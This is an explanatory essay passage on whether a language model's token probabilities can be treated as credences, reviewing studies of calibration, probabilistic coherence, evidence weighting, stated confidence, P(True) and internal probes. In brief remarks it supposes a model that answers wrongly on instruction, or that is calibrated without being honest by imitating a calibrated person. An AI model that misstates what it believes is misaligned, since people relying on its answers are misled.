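Base models give less extreme probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of heads after 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. When the prompt also stated how often the coin landed heads, the base models largely ignored it and still gave heads about 60% to 80%. The instruction-tuned versions did better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. A base model's 70% could be a good estimate of how often coins land heads when people write about coin tosses.

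Showing the models past flips worked better than stating the rate. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's bias, although even 100 didn't close the gap. Gupta and colleagues compared the predictions with Bayes' rule, which here amounts to keeping a running count of heads, $\alpha$, and tails, $\beta$, and predicting heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. They let old flips fade by multiplying both counts by a number $\gamma$ before adding each new flip:

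$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha+\mathbb{1}[\text{heads}] \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta+\mathbb{1}[\text{tails}]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, even a very long record counts for only about ten flips. In a test where the coin's bias switched from 75% heads to 25% after 50 flips, a rule with $\gamma$ below 1 fitted some models' predictions almost perfectly. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the models predict roughly as if they were Bayesian, not that they are explicitly Bayesian.

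Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their prompts. When the prompt is a list of past flips, predicting the next word is the same task as predicting the next toss, so the probability of "heads" is informative about the coin. The tasks differ when the prompt is "Flip a coin", because either answer is acceptable.

### The argument for treating the number as a credence

The case for treating a token probability as a credence has four premises:

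1. The probability summarizes the model's information about the answer.
2. It guides what the model says.
3. It is calibrated, or a simple correction can make it so.
4. It fits the model's other probabilities.

A number that met all four conditions would play much the same role in a model as a credence plays in a person. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes similar standards for calling something inside a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, use by the model in choosing its output, and uniformity (one method of reading the belief works across subjects). Each standard is a matter of degree, so a partial failure weakens the case but does not refute it.

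Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute confidence to a model. They use "credence" to mean a real internal state that helps to explain behavior, the same kind of state that people have. They conclude that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that current methods for measuring credences may not track them.

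### Information about the answer

The best support for the first premise comes from Herrmann and Levinstein, who point out that the next-token prediction is computed entirely from the last layer's vector at the last position. Anything the model has computed about the coin can affect the answer only through that vector.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some sceptics' argument that a language model can't have information about coins because it only predicts sequences of words. They think these sceptics mistakenly infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet it produced animals that track the truth about many things. Likewise, a model trained to predict worked exercises would do better if it could keep track of which side of the coin is up.

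A stronger objection is that the probability reflects other things too, such as the wording of the prompt and of the possible answers. Keeling and Street develop this by testing three rules for turning token probabilities into a credence. We can apply them to the earlier coin example, where " yes" had 0.40, " Yes" 0.10, the two spellings of "no" 0.35 and everything else 0.15:

| Rule | Credence in "yes" | Objection |
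|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of one "yes" token | 0.40 | Other tokens also mean yes |
| Add up all the tokens that mean yes | 0.50 | The credences in "yes" and "no" sum to only 0.85 |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 0.59 | It ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure" |

Including "probably" doesn't help, because there is no obvious way to combine, for example, a 0.40 probability of "yes" with a 0.12 probability of "probably". Two questions with the same meaning can also produce different probabilities, and nothing shows which one is the model's credence.

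These objections work against rules that equate a credence with a number read from the model. They are less damaging if the number is only evidence of a credence, as a hesitant voice is evidence of doubt. The rules can also differ little in practice. If "yes" and "no" together have 0.97 of the probability, the adding rule and the dividing rule differ by at most 0.03. The effect of rewording and the possibility that there is no credence to measure are harder to dismiss.

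### Guiding what the model writes

The second premise looks the safest of the four. At temperature 1, a model that gives "no" a probability of 0.7 writes "no" 70% of the time, which is a more direct connection than any human credence has to speech.

Sampling from token probabilities differs from the way a credence guides speech. A person who is 70% sure that the coin shows tails will say "tails" every time, whereas a model that samples "tails" with probability 0.7 will say it about seven times in ten. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is more like the person, but it gives the same answer whether the probability of "tails" is 0.51 or 0.99.

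The same credence can also lead a speaker to say different things, depending on what the speaker wants. Suppose we ask a model whether a coin is heads up and tell it to answer wrongly. If the coin shows tails, the true answer is "no", but a cooperative model might give "yes" a probability of 0.95, even though its information about the coin hasn't changed. The token probability measures how likely the model is to write a word given the whole prompt, and it matches the model's confidence in the answer only when the model is asked to answer honestly.

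Token probabilities also change with the user's sampling settings. Keeling and Street argue that a credence should depend on the model, not on the temperature someone chose. They tentatively suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full distribution. Reading raw logits achieves the same thing.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires that the network combine a representation with other information to determine its output. A link between the representation and the output is not enough. A token probability comes at the end of that process. The next step receives the chosen token but not its probability, although it can still draw on the internal vectors that produced the probability. If a model has a credence about the coin, it is more likely to be in those vectors than in the token probability.

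### Calibrated about what

Base models are often well calibrated on short answers, which supports the third premise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this calibration concerns whether a token comes next, not whether an assertion is true. On this view, a token probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often that token comes next in text.

The two kinds of calibration agree when the text that would follow is usually correct, as in a book of solved exercises, but differ when it isn't. If 30% of the people who write about a certain puzzle give the same wrong answer, a perfect predictor of their text would give that answer a probability of 0.3, even if it had all the information needed to solve the puzzle. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* also cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must invent facts at a minimum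 rate roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

Correcting the probabilities afterwards is in tension with the second premise. In an earlier example, a temperature of 2.12 turned an overconfident 0.95 into an accurate 0.80. The model still writes that answer 95% of the time, so the corrected probability no longer guides what it writes. Sampling at that temperature would fix this, but the model would then write its less likely answer more often, which usually means more mistakes.

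### Testing whether the probabilities fit together

At any one position, the softmax makes the token probabilities sum to 1, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can't add up to more than 1. This isn't evidence for the fourth premise, because it would also be true of a network with random parameters. Testing the premise requires comparing the model's answers to separate questions.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 when we ask whether the coin is heads up, and 0.20 when we ask whether it is tails up. Exactly one of these is true, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. If we could buy bets that pay one dollar at these prices, a bet on each side would cost 80 cents in total, and we would collect a dollar whichever way the coin lay. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and probabilities are coherent if they allow none.

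Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran such a test on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. Most of the items asked how two sentences were related, and the rest asked what a medical study had found. For every label they asked whether it was the right one and, separately, whether it was not. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off, using both its token probabilities and probabilities it stated in its reply. They also tested Jev, a closed model built to return a probability instead of text. These are the results for the 480 pairs of questions:

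| Model and reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |

Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of the pairs, as measured by its token probabilities. Random variation between runs and probability lost to tokens other than "yes" and "no" were both far too small to explain this. The model's stated probabilities were also incoherent, but they erred in the opposite direction.

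A preference for "no" could explain part of the result. For the label "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other, the average probability was 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation. If we treat these averages as one pair, the earlier calculation gives a preference of −1.21 on the log-odds scale. Removing it would give "entailment" a probability of 0.29 and its negation 0.71, which sum to 1. But the preference would have to vary with the wording, because the negated statements averaged 0.169 less than coherence requires, while "either X or Y" statements describing the same events averaged 0.232 less.

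Jev's better results suggest that training can improve coherence, though its developer hasn't published enough to show how. Jev still isn't fully coherent. When Li, He and Li asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

Base models also do badly on negation. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 12 base models of up to 14 billion parameters in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. In a typical item, "dog" should be a plausible next word after "A golden retriever is a" or "A golden retriever is not a", but not after both. The models satisfied this constraint better than an uninformed baseline on only 16% to 23% of items.

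A true continuation can have a tiny probability when many others are possible. In work by Richardson and colleagues, one small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". Before scoring the models, they rescaled this to 0.58 using an estimate of how many words were plausible there. The matching probability after "A computer is an" came to 0.001. The scores therefore depend partly on the rescaling, though the main results held under other choices. The same problem arises with a prompt such as "The coin is", where "heads" competes with "on", "now" and many other words, so a low probability for "heads" needn't mean doubt about the coin.

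Some models give much more consistent probabilities when they state their forecasts as numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events in the next day's stock returns, one event per conversation. The largest profit a bettor could guarantee from those probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. For a single pair of opposite statements, this measure is half the distance between the sum of their probabilities and 1, so Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities would have allowed a profit of about 15 cents.

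More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could make incoherence ten times worse. They also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Coherent beliefs can also be wrong, as when someone is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

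How much this weakens the fourth premise depends on how much coherence we require for beliefs. People aren't perfectly coherent either, and we still say that they have beliefs. Betz and Richardson (2023) argue in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief. But answering "no" to both a statement and its negation in two-fifths of cases is a serious failure that undermines the claim that those token probabilities were credences. It doesn't show that the model lacked credences, since its stated answers were more coherent.

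### How much evidence is behind a prediction

Beliefs also have to respond correctly to new evidence. Two people might both think a coin of unknown bias has a 0.5 chance of landing heads next, one after seeing one head in two tosses and the other after seeing 20 in 40. If every bias seemed equally likely to them at first, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. One more head then raises the first person's probability to 0.60, but the second's only to 0.51.

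Li, Wu and colleagues call the current prediction a belief's content and the number of new tosses it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave models earlier evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, then added $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$, and fitted the new prediction as

$$p=c+a\pi+S\kappa \qquad\text{with weight}\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $a$ measures how much of the old evidence still counts, $S$ measures the effect of the new tosses, and $c$ is a constant. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 0.78 and $S$ is 0.195, so the weight is 64.

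The models saw the old tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, which is the same evidence. They answered either with the chance of heads on the next toss or with the expected number of heads in the next hundred. Every number in this table should be 64:

| Model | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
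| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model, was no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion parameters. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. If the models miscounted, they answered from the wrong total. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that the models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief and work it out again from the text each time.

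A single credence of 0.5 doesn't reveal its weight in people either, so a token probability is no worse in that respect. The problem for the belief argument is that models revise their probabilities differently after a record than after its summary, whereas a model with one belief about the coin would revise it the same way after both. The newest closed models may be more consistent. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons first. In support of the belief argument, Li, Wu and colleagues cite Smolin and Wilder as finding that a single hidden degree of belief predicts the outputs of strong models.

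The tracking task allows a similar check. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, adding one more person who turns the coin over should lower that probability to about 0.1. The probability would barely change if it came from a general preference for "no".

### Confidence stated in words

The simplest alternative to reading probabilities is to ask the model how sure it is. Keeling and Street object that a single reply can't directly reveal a credence, because sampling might have produced a different number. We can avoid this problem by averaging all the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, as Li, Wu and colleagues did for numbers from 0 to 100. That average may still differ from the model's other probabilities.

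In the smaller models, the token probability and the numerical estimate often disagreed. Li, Wu and colleagues measured how closely each reading followed the share of heads in the evidence, where 1 means it followed exactly and 0 means it didn't respond. Llama-3.1-8B's token probability for the next toss scored 0.74 when the prompt gave a record of 64 tosses and 0.01 when the prompt only stated the rate. Its numerical estimate followed the stated rate more closely than the record, for which it scored 0.02. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the numerical estimate scored 0.97 with the record, so the two readings were closer together.

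Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in three instruction-tuned models. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo reported 100 out of 100 for every answer, although both got roughly a third of them wrong. Their scores were therefore useless for finding the errors. Questions about causes gave a more mixed picture:

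| Model | Accuracy when stated confidence was below 95 (%) | Accuracy at 95 or above (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71 | 72 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 56 | 71 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's may have done so by chance, because it was below 95 on only about 26 questions. Stated confidence also depended on how the models were asked for it. When Pawitan and Holmes asked for fair betting odds on the same kind of question, GPT-4o gave even odds 55% of the time, which would mean a confidence of only 50%. The models may have misunderstood "odds", however.

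Token probabilities only partly explained the models' stated confidence. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models had no coherent internal sense of confidence. That may be less true of newer models, since Li, He and Li cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

Stated probabilities are also coarse. In the test of negation, Qwen3.8-27B used only eight values in 960 answers, and 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95. Coarse scores can be coherent, since 0.05 and 0.95 sum to 1, but they leave many answers tied when we decide which to check.

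### P(True)

P(True) is the probability that a model gives to its own answer being true. We show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "True". For a coin question, the prompt might end:

> Proposed answer: no. Is the proposed answer true or false?

P(True) is especially convenient on the letter task because the true-or-false judgment takes only one token, while the answer "yaah" may take one or four. It also concerns a claim, which is closer to what a credence is about than the probability of writing a particular string.

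P(True) is still a token probability, so the model may be biased toward "True" whatever answer is proposed. The earlier cautions about renormalizing and about whose turn contains the answer also apply. On a coin question, we can check coherence by proposing "yes" and "no" in separate prompts, since the two values of P(True) should sum to 1.

P(True) may be less informative on coin-flip questions than on trivia. Judging a trivia answer can be easier than producing one, because a model may recognize a capital city that it couldn't recall. But to judge whether "no" is right on a coin-flip question, the model has to track every flip, just as it would to answer the question. If the prompt includes the chain of thought, the model can instead copy the conclusion from there, and P(True) will be high for the same reason that the answer's own probability is high.

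The best measure for predicting correctness seems to depend on the kind of model, though the evidence comes from different models and questions and doesn't give a strict ranking. For a base model giving short answers, the answer's own token probability is the best starting point, because it is often well calibrated and the model hasn't been trained to report its confidence. Instruction-tuned models can be overconfident in both their token probabilities and their stated numbers, so P(True) is also worth testing. For a reasoning model, the final token probability is often the weakest measure, because it tends to be near 1 after any chain of thought. Training the model to state its confidence, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues did, can help.

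A fair comparison on the coin-flip and last-letter tasks would compute all three scores for the same answers, using problems long enough that the model gets perhaps a quarter of them wrong. It should report calibration and AUC separately for each kind of model, with and without a chain of thought.

### Useful without being a belief

The deflationary position is that a token probability can predict whether an answer is right without being a belief. In Mallappa's study, chain length predicted correctness better than token confidence did, and nobody would call chain length a belief. A token probability could likewise merely correlate with being right.

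This reading avoids most of the objections above. If we choose the score that works best on questions with known answers, it doesn't matter whether the model's true credence in "yes" is 0.40, 0.50 or 0.59. Incoherence matters only when it makes the predictions worse. We can also correct the number without changing what the model writes, because the number no longer has to guide what it writes.

Keeling and Street reject a version of this deflationary reading as an account of what researchers mean. Many of the researchers who developed these methods want models to be honest, and a model can be calibrated without being honest if it imitates a calibrated person. To tell whether a model says what it believes, we need to know what it believes. That is a good reason to want a measure of belief and not just a useful score, but it doesn't show that token probabilities measure belief. The deflationary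 reading is enough for deciding which coin answers to check.

Herrmann and Levinstein would look for beliefs inside the network, using probes. A probe is a small separate model that estimates from the network's internal vectors whether the language model treats a sentence as true. Early probes were more than 80% accurate on simple facts, but in Herrmann and Levinstein's tests their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations. The probes had apparently picked up something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probe readings were rarely exactly coherent, but modest adjustments generally made them so. It too treats the readings as estimates, not direct observations of a credence.

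The coin task would be a good place to try this, because we know the coin's true state after each person's turn. We could train a probe to read "the coin shows heads" from the vectors, then test it on "the coin does not show tails" and on names it hasn't seen. The more important test would be to change the part of the vector that the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it did, we would have found something the model uses to answer, and we could compare its strength with the token probability.
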